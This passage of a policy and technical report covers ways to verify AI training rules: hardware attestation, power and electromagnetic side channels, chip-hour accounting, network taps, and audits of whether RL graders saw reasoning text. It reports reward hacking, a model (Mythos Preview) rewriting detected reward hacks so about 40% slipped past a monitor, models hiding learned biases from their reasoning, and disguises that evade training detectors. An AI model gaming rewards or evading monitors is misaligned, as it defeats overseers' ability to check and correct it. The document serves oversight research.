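These steps don't check the chip's design. Open designs already exist for the part that holds the keys, including Google's OpenTitan and the industry project Caliptra, which Nvidia and AMD have agreed to adopt. Outside experts can search a published design for hidden functions. They would also have to confirm that the manufactured chip matches the design, and that the open component controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

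For this, inspectors could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chips. A modern chip can have 100 layers, but inspectors could save time by scanning only the security component, or by stripping many copies at once, each to a different depth. The vendor would have to disclose at least part of its design, which it may regard as a trade secret. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several checks carried out by neutral third parties.

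A separate guarantee processor makes this easier, because inspectors have a much smaller chip to examine. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three from different manufacturers and accepting the answer that at least two of them give. A cheater would then have to corrupt two suppliers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme that needs no chip that both sides trust. The scheme captures evidence with taps on the network cables and never relies on hardware signing keys as the only defence against tampering.

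## What do power draw, memory use and computation give away?

A verifier that doesn't trust a chip's signed reports can measure the chip from outside, such as with a sensor clamped around its power cable. The verifier can also check whether the declared model, data and hardware are consistent, because training a model of a given size takes a predictable amount of computation and memory. Power measurements are good for detecting that a chip is training a model, but much less useful for identifying the model's design.

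### Arithmetic that a declaration must satisfy

In the forward pass, each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, so training needs roughly six operations per active weight per token:

```
operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens
```

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its 405 billion weights for every token, on 15.6 trillion tokens. This took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a developer declared a run of this size on 16,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run must have lasted about 69 days. A developer who declared 30 days would need to explain the difference.

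Memory gives a second check. A common recipe does most of its arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and uses an optimiser called AdamW. For each weight, the chips then store:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of the weight;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, which the optimiser updates;
- 8 bytes for the optimiser's two running averages.

At 16 bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 6.5 terabytes of memory, or at least 81 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The intermediate results of each training step take up additional memory.

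Because a mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each token, it needs a lot of memory for the amount of computing it does:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 405 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active weights per token | 405 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Training operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Memory at 16 bytes per weight | 6.5 TB | 25.6 TB |
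| Operations per token for each byte of memory | 0.375 | 0.011 |

The last figure is 33 times lower for DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek used the Muon optimiser, which normally stores one running average per weight instead of two, so the real memory figure was probably smaller. That would narrow the gap only slightly.

The comparison works only if the verifier knows how many tokens the run used. An ordinary model with 1.6 trillion weights, trained on about 1 trillion tokens, would match DeepSeek's model in total computation and memory. Few developers would train such a large model on so little text, but the verifier would still want separate evidence of the token count, such as a committed dataset.

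Other design choices change the ratio. A looped transformer uses each weight several times per token, so four passes would raise the ratio from 0.375 to 1.5. If it were also a mixture of experts that used a quarter of its weights at a time, the ratio would return to 0.375, and the model would look like an ordinary transformer. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which raises the number of operations per weight from about six to about eight.

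These totals can't distinguish some designs. A deep, narrow model can have as many weights as a shallow, wide one. Softmax and linear attention need similar amounts of computation on short texts, although the difference grows with length. The totals are almost useless for clauses C and D of the example rule, because changing the loss or penalising the reasoning text adds very little computation. They can't help with clause E either, because training on text from an undeclared model takes no more computation than training on any other text.

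These measurements may be more useful for clause B once the model is in use. Generating text takes about two operations per active weight per token. If a model took four latent reasoning steps before each token, it would need about ten operations per weight. An unexplained excess could therefore point to hidden reasoning, but it could also have an innocent cause, such as a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all, discarding the wrong ones.

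All these checks compare the declared figures with one another. To compare them with what actually happened, the verifier has to measure how much computing the chips did. A power meter gives only a rough estimate, because the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates from measurements of Nvidia A100 chips that, in the worst case, a meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. It falls to 5.9% under the strictest conditions considered in the paper, which include re-running the declared work.

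### Is the chip training a model?

Changes in power draw over time reveal more than the total. During inference, a chip runs only forward passes. Training adds backward passes and optimiser updates. An update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so power dips while it runs. A classifier can learn these patterns from power recordings of known workloads.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data transfers. They sampled the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips in one machine. The runs included training models with up to 70 billion weights, running finished models, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a chip was training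 a model. Accuracy was above 99% when the classifier learned from eight types of chip and was tested on the ninth.

It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings that contained no training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips running only inference would have about 300 wrongly flagged at any moment, so inspectors would need to look for alarms that persisted. A more serious problem is that the readings come from the chip's own software, so an operator could forge them or replay readings from innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume protected hardware that reads the counters and signs the results. That hardware would depend on the same kinds of security as attestation.

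Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoid this dependence in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by using a sensor that the verifier owns. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings of undisguised work covered 17 open language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. It performed almost as well with 256 times fewer samples, so a verifier could use a much slower sensor.

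The experiment covered only one chip, and every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. If a frontier run took longer than five seconds per step, the verifier would need longer recordings. The probe also requires physical access to the machine, and probably someone on site to make sure nobody tampers with it.

### Comparing the work with the declaration

A verifier can also record an operator's declared work and flag anything that looks different, without needing examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. All the AI work used a small transformer with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

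The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds of their start. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time.

These results depend on a complete and honest reference recording. When the reference contained only text generation, the monitor raised the alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so the omission was obvious. An operator could cause a less obvious failure by secretly training while the verifier recorded the reference. In one test, adding 18 recordings of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one hidden run completely, with no extra alarms on the declared work.

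Verifiers would therefore have to witness the reference recording and test the monitor regularly with known training. They would also need to record the reference on several days, because a monitor that used a few minutes of one day's text generation as its reference wrongly flagged 29% of the text generation on other days.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor responded to non-AI work as well as to training, and it flagged a run that computed updates but discarded them all. An inspector would still have to find out what the chip had done.

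Kimpson also ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings. One labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other classified nearly all of those recordings correctly but missed one hidden training run entirely. Both studies used the same type of chip but different sampling and filtering, so high accuracy in one set-up may not carry over to another.

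### Power at the scale of a data centre

A meter on a building's power supply measures the combined power draw of all its chips. In a large training run, the chips all compute at once and then all exchange gradients at once, so the total rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect this rhythm. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or slow down, so the method tracks it with an algorithm also used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.

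The tests of the algorithm used synthetic data. Each simulated data centre ran one main job, either training or inference, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. With the threshold set to flag 1% of inference cases by mistake, the algorithm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

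A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% error rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day. To judge a whole run, Kimpson and colleagues combine the periods in a test that is meant to flag no more than one innocent data centre in 1,000, however long the verifier watches.

The simulated training follows published measurements of real data centres, but the inference model was built for the study and hasn't been compared with real power traces. A real data centre might also contain other regular loads. Large batches of inference and permitted training can both produce a similar rhythm.

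A battery could remove the rhythm from the measured load entirely by discharging while the chips compute and recharging while they exchange gradients. Operators may install energy storage anyway, because large swings in power cause problems for the electricity grid. The verifier could respond by adding a meter on the battery or between it and the chips.

### How well disguises work

All four studies of training detection also tested operators who tried to hide what they were doing:

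| Study | Detection of disguised training | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 92.2% on average for types of disguise the classifier hadn't seen; 43% for the hardest | No overall figure |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three unseen disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra test | 28–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of recordings, across five disguises | No overall figure |
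| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated | For the most effective disguise, 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day | No loss of speed, but 93% more computing to reach the same loss |

The detection rates aren't directly comparable, because the disguises differed. Kimpson did not include the disguise that caused the most trouble in the two studies above it, and none of its disguises adapted to the monitor. Rahman and Tajdari went furthest in testing adaptive disguises, some of which exploited knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that was spread over several chips, which is the more relevant case for frontier models, but they tried only four such disguises.

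Disguising a run slows it down, which could deter some cheaters. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, the disguises would stretch a 90-day run to between 125 and 293 days on the same chips. A government with spare chips might accept that. The slowdown also matters much less if only a short phase of the run is forbidden. If reinforcement learning took 1.4% of a run's chip-hours, as in the example from the first section, the slowest of these disguises would raise that to only about 4.6% of the original total.

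Kimpson and colleagues measured the extra computing the disguise needed by training a model with only 30 million weights, so the figure might be quite different for a frontier model. Another version of the disguise needed 267% more computing, and they still detected every simulated run within six hours.

Detecting training can expose a secret run in a data centre that has declared only inference. Detection alone does not show whether the run used a permitted design, because permitted and forbidden runs would both count as training. Reinforcement learning is also harder to detect, because it resembles inference while the model is generating answers.

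### Recognising layers from electromagnetic signals

Finer measurements of power draw can reveal parts of a model's architecture. A chip usually runs each operation in a network as a separate small program, one after another. Power draw drops briefly between programs, so a recording of it splits into segments. The shape of each segment depends on the type of operation, and its length depends partly on the size of the layer.

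In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) inferred networks' architectures using a $3 magnetic sensor placed within millimetres of a chip's power cable. They trained a classifier on recordings of 500 networks, then tested it on others as each processed a single batch of inputs. On an Nvidia Titan V, it correctly identified the operation in 96.8% of the signal's samples. It recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. Separate models estimated details of the convolutional layers, such as filter size, with 96–97% accuracy. The networks were mostly image classifiers, with some older recurrent designs, and the experiments covered inference but not training.

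In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues extended the range from millimetres to metres and added transformers. They used a radio antenna to pick up signals that vary with the chip's memory traffic. Memory traffic is easier to record and label than radio signals, so they first trained their classifier on memory recordings from 2,300 networks, then adjusted it with radio recordings from 260 more.

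They tested it on another 260 networks, including variants of BERT, an early language transformer, running on five consumer graphics chips. From a metre away, it labelled 97.6% of the signal with the correct layer type and correctly estimated 94% of the layers' settings, such as the number of attention heads. In tests on one of these chips, the layer accuracy was 86.7% at five metres and 42.3% at seven. The method also worked through glass, wood and concrete walls.

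The classifier was much less accurate when the software or chip differed from those it was trained on. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on networks written with the software library PyTorch and tested it on ones written with TensorFlow, layer accuracy fell to 66.9%. Training on both libraries restored it to at least 95%. Layer accuracy averaged 70.5% when the training and test chips belonged to different generations. A verifier could reduce these problems by collecting training data on the declared chip and software.

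A new type of layer would be harder to identify, because the classifier can only recognise types it has learned. This is a serious weakness for clause A, where the forbidden design may be one that nobody outside the company has seen. The classifier also treats transformer layers as a single type, so the results don't show whether it could distinguish softmax attention from linear attention. For clause B, a verifier might count how many times the layers run before each output token, but neither study tested this. Like the weights, the signals from a finished model can't settle clauses C, D or E.

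sept-usc's *Wave*, a research tool published on GitHub, works at a level of detail between these approaches. It uses a chip's performance counters to learn about the model the chip is running. Rahman and Tajdari report that it distinguishes families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy, but that reading the counters makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. That might be acceptable for an occasional test but not for continuous monitoring of a training run.

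Developers have good reason to resist the more detailed measurements. Maia and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both present their methods as ways to steal trade secrets, and suggest how owners could block them. Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, go further, using electromagnetic signals to infer a network's weights. They also found leakage from language models from a metre away, through glass. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that used physical signals to reconstruct users' text from the experts a model chose. A treaty would therefore have to control who could see the raw recordings, perhaps by requiring that they be analysed inside a sealed device that released only a verdict.

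### From one chip to a cluster

None of these studies reports a compliance check on a large cluster. The largest real machines in the training-detection experiments had eight chips, and the electromagnetic studies measured one chip at a time. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat their data-centre test with an external meter and real training on many chips, but they don't yet have the equipment.

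Recovering an architecture would be especially difficult at that scale because each chip may run only some of the layers, and signals from neighbouring chips would overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate these signals but leave this to future work. A verifier would also have to recognise backward passes and exchanges between chips, which the inference experiments didn't include.

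Testing a declared architecture might be easier than discovering an unknown one. The verifier could run the declared training code on the same type of chip, record the signals and compare them with those from the real run. This would extend Kimpson's method from declared inference to declared training. But Kimpson used the same small transformer for all the AI work, so it isn't yet clear whether a forbidden layer or an extra pass through the network would change the signal enough to raise an alarm.

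## Can a verifier tell reinforcement learning from other training?

Sensors can pick up signs that a chip is training a model, but not what the developer rewarded. Clause D of the example rule depends on what was rewarded, and so would any rule that limited reinforcement learning or required a certain kind of reward.

Such a rule would apply to very large models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. There are few public figures for reinforcement learning's share of frontier computing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls the scale of OpenAI's reinforcement learning commercially sensitive, and guesses that the run behind GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens.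 For comparison, the first stage of DeepSeek-V4's training used 33 trillion. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still described pre-training as the largest single use of training compute.

### When supervised training becomes reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates a text x with probability p(x), and a grader gives it a reward R. The simplest update follows the policy gradient, the direction that raises the average reward fastest:

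```
E[ R(x) ∇log p(x) ]
```

E is the average over texts that the current model generates, and ∇log p(x) is the change in the weights that makes x more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on x uses the same ∇log p(x), because the next-token loss for a whole text is −log p(x). If every reward is 0 or 1, the failures contribute nothing to the average:

```
E[ R(x) ∇log p(x) ] = P(success) × E[ ∇log p(x) | success ]
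```

One step of reinforcement learning equals the success rate times a supervised step on the model's own successful outputs. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones have gradients g₁ and g₂. The reinforcement-learning step is (g₁ + g₂)/8, while the supervised step is (g₁ + g₂)/2. The developer can cancel the difference by changing the learning rate.

Many methods first subtract the average reward, so each right answer here would count as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. This makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction.

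The equivalence holds only if the training outputs come from the current model. A developer that generates a million answers once and trains on the correct ones for many steps will soon be using text that no longer reflects what the model would write. If it generates and filters a new batch after every update, it is doing reinforcement learning, even though its code contains only supervised fine-tuning. A verifier can't use the weight traces discussed earlier to distinguish these cases, because those traces depend mainly on the training text.

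A ban on "reinforcement learning" would miss filtered fine-tuning unless it covered the whole loop of sampling, scoring and training. The ban could apply to any procedure in which a model generates text, that text is scored or filtered by a program, a model or a person, and the result affects the later training of the model or its successors. Because the model may have written some web pages, the regulator would probably need to exempt ordinary web-page filtering.

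Clause D has the same gap. A developer could throw away every answer whose reasoning mentions a forbidden goal, fine-tune on the rest, and say it had used no reinforcement learning. A tighter version would read: "No score, ranking or filter that affects training may depend on the reasoning text."

### What the developer would have to record

Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. Generation still tends to take most of the chips' time, because producing text one token at a time uses them inefficiently. If chips ran at 40% of their top speed in training and 5% in generation (illustrative figures), generation would take 73% of the time.

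During that time, the chips do much the same work as when they serve users, but the text they produce goes somewhere else and new weights keep arriving from the training chips. The developer would have to log both, and a verifier could check the transfers with network taps. One full copy of DeepSeek-V4's weights is 3.2 terabytes, so its transfer would be hard to miss.

Serving users can also be part of the loop if the developer trains on their conversations and ratings. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) proposes a way to test for this without training records. An auditor uploads documents containing triggers, asks questions about them, gives feedback, and later checks whether the triggers shift the model's behaviour. The study placed the canaries in the training data under controlled conditions, so it shows that canaries can leave a trace but not that they would survive a real developer's filtering.

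*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) instead looks for signs that a developer used particular prompts. Prompts that the model already handled well leave only weak traces because, by the arithmetic above, if all eight answers are right, each reward minus the average is zero and the model doesn't change. Neither test can show whether a grader read the reasoning text.

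In random sampling, a random number picks each token according to the model's probabilities. The developer would have to commit to the random seeds in advance and log the exact checkpoint, prompt and output. A verifier could then run the whole output through the checkpoint in one forward pass and confirm that the random numbers would have picked those tokens. This takes much less time than generating the text again, but a tiny rounding difference can change which token is picked when the random number falls near the boundary between two tokens' probability ranges.

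The log also has to include discarded outputs. Otherwise, a developer could generate many answers, delete those with unwelcome reasoning and log only the rest. The deletion would act as a reward for avoiding that reasoning, but it wouldn't appear in the reward code.

Developers often train asynchronously, with some chips generating text while others update the weights, to keep the chips busy. A long answer may begin under one version of the model and end under another, so the log needs to record which version produced each part. The programs that generate text and the programs that train on it may also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The work on bit-for-bit identical results described earlier addresses this mismatch, so it helps verifiers as well as developers.

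A verifier can rebuild a self-contained coding task from saved files, but a live website the model used in training may have since changed or disappeared. The developer would have to save everything each tool returned so that the verifier could replay the model's side of the exchange. If a network tap hashed each page as it arrived, the developer would find it harder to invent one afterwards.

If the grader is a program, the verifier needs its code and exact inputs. If the grader is a model, the verifier also needs a committed checkpoint, the instructions and the random seed. A person's judgement can't be replayed, so the log would have to contain the instructions, a signed rating and everything the person saw. If human raters see the reasoning and the developer trains a reward model on their ratings, their opinions of the reasoning can influence later training even when the reward model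 reads only final answers.

Developers already keep some of these records to find bugs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 training environments. The records contain the text and reward of every tool result, any errors, and the reason each session ended. Automated checks look for signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. The team also rebuilt the graded work from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it actually did.

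*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends storing each part of the reward separately, along with the version of the reward code. It allows logging only a sample of training outputs if the volume is too high. A regulator concerned about rare violations would want every output logged. At four bytes per token, ten trillion tokens would take up 40 terabytes, less than 13 checkpoints of DeepSeek-V4 would. Screenshots and tool results could add much more.

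Hashing these records would protect them from later changes. *FSPO* (2026) ties its reported training results to records of the source code, settings and evaluator, including whether anyone had edited the code since its last saved version. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) records every environment step and optimiser update in a chain of hashes and replays the environment from its starting seed. Like any commitment, an intact chain doesn't prove where the record came from. An early version of the scheme also hashed a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical updates had different hashes.

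### Proving which score a reward model gave

A developer may not want to hand over its reward model. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that returns each score with a proof that a committed reward model produced it. The proof also covers the number format and the version of the checking program, and it hides the input and most information about the weights.

Producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds for reward models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights and texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, and checking one took 2 to 5 seconds. At 50 seconds each, producing a million proofs one after another would take about 19 months, so a verifier would have to ask for proofs for only a sample of the rewards. The proof also uses a whole-number version of the reward model, which agreed with the original on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons between pairs of answers. A developer would need to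 use that version during training for the proofs to describe the rewards actually given.

The proof has a more serious gap for clause D. It starts after the program has turned the text into lists of numbers, so it doesn't cover that conversion. The service records hashes of the prompt and response, but it doesn't prove that the numbers came from that text. A developer could record a hash of the final answer alone while scoring the answer and the reasoning together. Closing this gap would require a proof of the conversion, or an auditor who could see the text and repeat the conversion.

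Even then, the verifier would need to connect the score to the change in the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge design that would eventually do this, but they list reinforcement learning among their open problems.

### What developers have said about reasoning text

In December 2025, Anthropic added a clarification to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed several accidents:

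| Model | How the reasoning reached the grader | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error, mostly near the end of training | Less than 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A separate technical error that let reward code read it | About 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Models used as graders had access to it | 1.5% of training attempts |

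The error that affected Mythos Preview also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says the error was limited to tasks involving computer interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering environments. Redwood Research also lists an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, which it attributes to unclear priorities about whether to keep reasoning away from graders.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally used reasoning text in training after it built an automatic detector and scanned earlier training runs. Redwood Research had previously praised the company for apparently keeping such text out, so even specialists who followed the subject closely had not seen the problem from outside.

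The later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the more guarded claim that OpenAI is "fairly confident" there was no significant direct pressure from grading the reasoning. This allows for an insignificant amount, which the word "never" in clause D rules out.

### Checking clause D from the records

A verifier could first check the reward code to see whether any grader receives the model's reasoning. But different teams may write the code for different environments, and a shared program that none of them wrote may pass the reasoning to a grader. So the verifier would also need the exact inputs each grader received.

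Redwood Research suggests that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the error in Mythos Preview's training. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is 99.98%. For the earlier error in Opus 4.6, that chance would be at most 1%. Sampling each environment separately would help catch errors confined to a few environments. Taking five inputs from each of *Avalon-M1*'s 147 environments would mean reading only 735. With a complete log, a program could search every grader input for passages copied from the reasoning.

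A search for copied text would miss a summary of the reasoning, or a number calculated from it. To catch these, Redwood Research proposes changing the reasoning while keeping everything else the same, then rerunning the reward function. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, it depends on the reasoning.

This test works much better when the grader is deterministic. If changing the reasoning alters 1% of a deterministic grader's scores, 300 tests have a 95% chance of showing at least one change. Suppose instead that a grader disagrees with itself 3% of the time, and access to the reasoning raises this to 4%. The verifier would then need about 5,300 comparisons with changed reasoning and 5,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

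Random changes could still miss a grader that reacts only to rare statements. Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accident describes a hypothetical grader that penalises the model only when its reasoning mentions a misaligned goal, which happens in 0.1% of the affected attempts. With 1.5% of all attempts affected, the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in a million. A verifier should therefore insert such statements deliberately. OpenAI's published evidence rules out a large effect on rewards, but Redwood Research thinks a small, harmful effect is possible.

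A model's outputs alone may reveal little about the reward used to train it. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that researchers trained by reinforcement learning to follow simple biases, such as approving every loan application from a Canadian. The model learned to follow these biases but rarely mentioned them in its reasoning.

AI inspectors could read far more outputs than people could, but a cheating developer might edit the log to fool them. In tests, Anthropic's training monitor reliably detected about 90% of a set of reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The company then let Mythos Preview, which could see the monitor's reasoning, rewrite some of the detected examples up to 50 times each. About 40% of these examples fell below the threshold for a severe issue.

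Finally, the verifier has to confirm that the developer trained on the logged rewards. It could re-run a sample of the weight updates using the logged outputs and rewards, then compare the results with the next checkpoint. Without this step, a developer could log rewards from a clean grader but train on rewards from a different one.

### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

A developer could pass all these checks and still train a model to tidy up its reasoning. Anthropic used text from earlier models for some supervised training of Mythos Preview, and some of the filters for this text had access to the reasoning. The original clause D would allow this, but the tighter version would not.

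A model can also inherit habits from earlier models without any new filtering. Anthropic traces the practice back through successive models to some that had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. To investigate this, a verifier would need training records for a model's ancestors, including unreleased ones.

Rewards for final answers can also affect a model's reasoning. If a grader penalises certain statements in the answer, the model may learn to avoid them everywhere. Redwood Research thinks this spillover and training on earlier models' outputs could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's small accident, and warns against focusing too much on direct grading. A rule against spillover would be hard to write, since almost any reward for an answer might influence the reasoning behind it.

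OpenAI has measured how well a model can control its reasoning text when instructed to, which is one possible result of such pressure. This ability rose during GPT-6 Astra's reinforcement learning, and in September 2026 the company was still investigating why. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reported that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase it. A regulator could require this measurement at several checkpoints during reinforcement learning and investigate any sharp rise, even if every grader input was clean.

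## How could an undeclared training run be ruled out?

No check on the declared run can rule out the breach of clause E described earlier, in which a forbidden model writes training text for a permitted one. The verifier would need to find the forbidden model or the run that produced it.

Text written by the forbidden model is easy to move. At four bytes per token, a million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each would take up 40 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. A model the size of DeepSeek-V4 would need about 10^21 operations to write them, a ten-thousandth of what the first stage of its training took. Policy analysts already worry about such transfers between companies. The US think tank IFP, for example, recommends that Congress and several federal agencies help industry counter "adversarial distillation" of American models.

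The forbidden training run is a better search target than the text it makes possible because the run is much larger. It could take place in a data centre known or unknown to the verifier.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

In a known data centre, the verifier can audit computing time much as an accountant audits money. It works out how long the chips could have run, subtracts the declared work and the idle time, and asks the operator to explain the rest. For 100,000 chips over 90 days, the figures might be:

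```
capacity        100,000 × 24 × 90   = 216 million chip-hours
declared work                       = 190 million
idle time                           =  26 million
unexplained     216 − 190 − 26      =   0
```

The recorded chip-hours add up to the total capacity, but every figure is an estimate. If the combined error could be as much as 5% of capacity, up to 10.8 million chip-hours could be unaccounted for, the equivalent of 5,000 chips running for the whole period. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the rate assumed in an earlier example, those chips could do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, about 60% more than the first stage of DeepSeek-V4's training used.

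*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would ban training runs above a set size, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 operations in this data centre, the verifier would have to reduce its margin of error to 0.32%.

A verifier can look for undeclared training by subtracting declared work and idle time from a cluster's total chip-hours, but either figure could be wrong. To measure the declared work, the verifier can re-run a sample of jobs and time them. The sample has to include small jobs because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, an operator can split a large workload into small ones that look innocent. Idle time is harder to check because some of it is unavoidable. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about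 one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 48 a day, and its operator could exaggerate how long each one lasted. A power meter might reveal that supposedly idle chips were working, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that it can't confirm by itself that the declared work ran.

Counting chip-hours can also miss spare capacity, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time waiting for memory and typically uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity. The verifier could also check that declared jobs fill nearly all of the memory. The analysis *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that declared work should explain more than 95% of the computation or memory, but notes that nobody had demonstrated a robust version of such accounting.

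### Network taps and replay

A hidden run is of little use if its results can't leave the machines, so verifiers could monitor the cables with network taps, which copy or fingerprint the traffic on a data link. Baker and colleagues compare several places to put them. Taps between a chip and its memory would reveal the most but would be very difficult to install. Taps between servers or racks are more practical, though they reveal less of what each chip is doing.

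Cankaya and colleagues put their tap at the edge of the data centre, where all the traffic to and from the outside world passes through a "Secure Gateway Device":

1. A unit called an active warden overwrites parts of each packet's header that the sender could use to hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information.
2. Another processor hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.
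3. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives.

The prover can recompute the hashes to check that the verifier's processor isn't sending out secrets, and similar splitters let the verifier check the warden. The warden needs random numbers, and either side could hide a message in them if it chose them alone. Each side therefore commits to a number and then reveals it, and the warden combines the two by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result or needs to trust the other's processor.

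Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover sends the matching records to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared program on the recorded input and compares the output. The prover must therefore keep all its records. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these would take up at most 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million in hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

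The gateway has one large leak. The replay has to tolerate small deviations caused by rounding, and a dishonest operator could use this tolerance to send about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. With 200,000 chips generating text at full speed, that is roughly 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay could remove most of this leak. The gateway also exists only as a design, which Cankaya and colleagues made for data centres that serve models to customers.

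*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, extends the idea to training. In a data centre that serves users, the taps could surround groups of a few hundred chips, but chips used for training exchange so much data that the taps might have to surround the entire cluster. The prover would also supply a list of which jobs produced which traffic, and the auditing facility would check the list on random samples. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

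Training across several sites is awkward under this system, because gradients have to leave one perimeter and enter another. If both sites are monitored, the verifier can check that whatever leaves one arrives at the other. It may have to sample the links at random because there is so much data.

Taps at the perimeter don't stop a forbidden training run inside it. The resulting model could stay in the building and write training text for the declared model without anything suspicious crossing the gateway. To prevent this, the verifier could require every training document to match either incoming gateway traffic or the output of a declared job that the verifier can replay. This would help with clause E, but a document from outside could still have been written by a forbidden model at another site.

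### Limiting what each task can hold

When a verifier replays a job on machines it controls, it may learn the developer's secrets. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a check that doesn't require the verifier to read the code. The prover divides its work into separate tasks and shows that each one stays below limits on input size, output size and computation. Each task must start from the same frozen copy of the model and code, which the prover committed to in advance.

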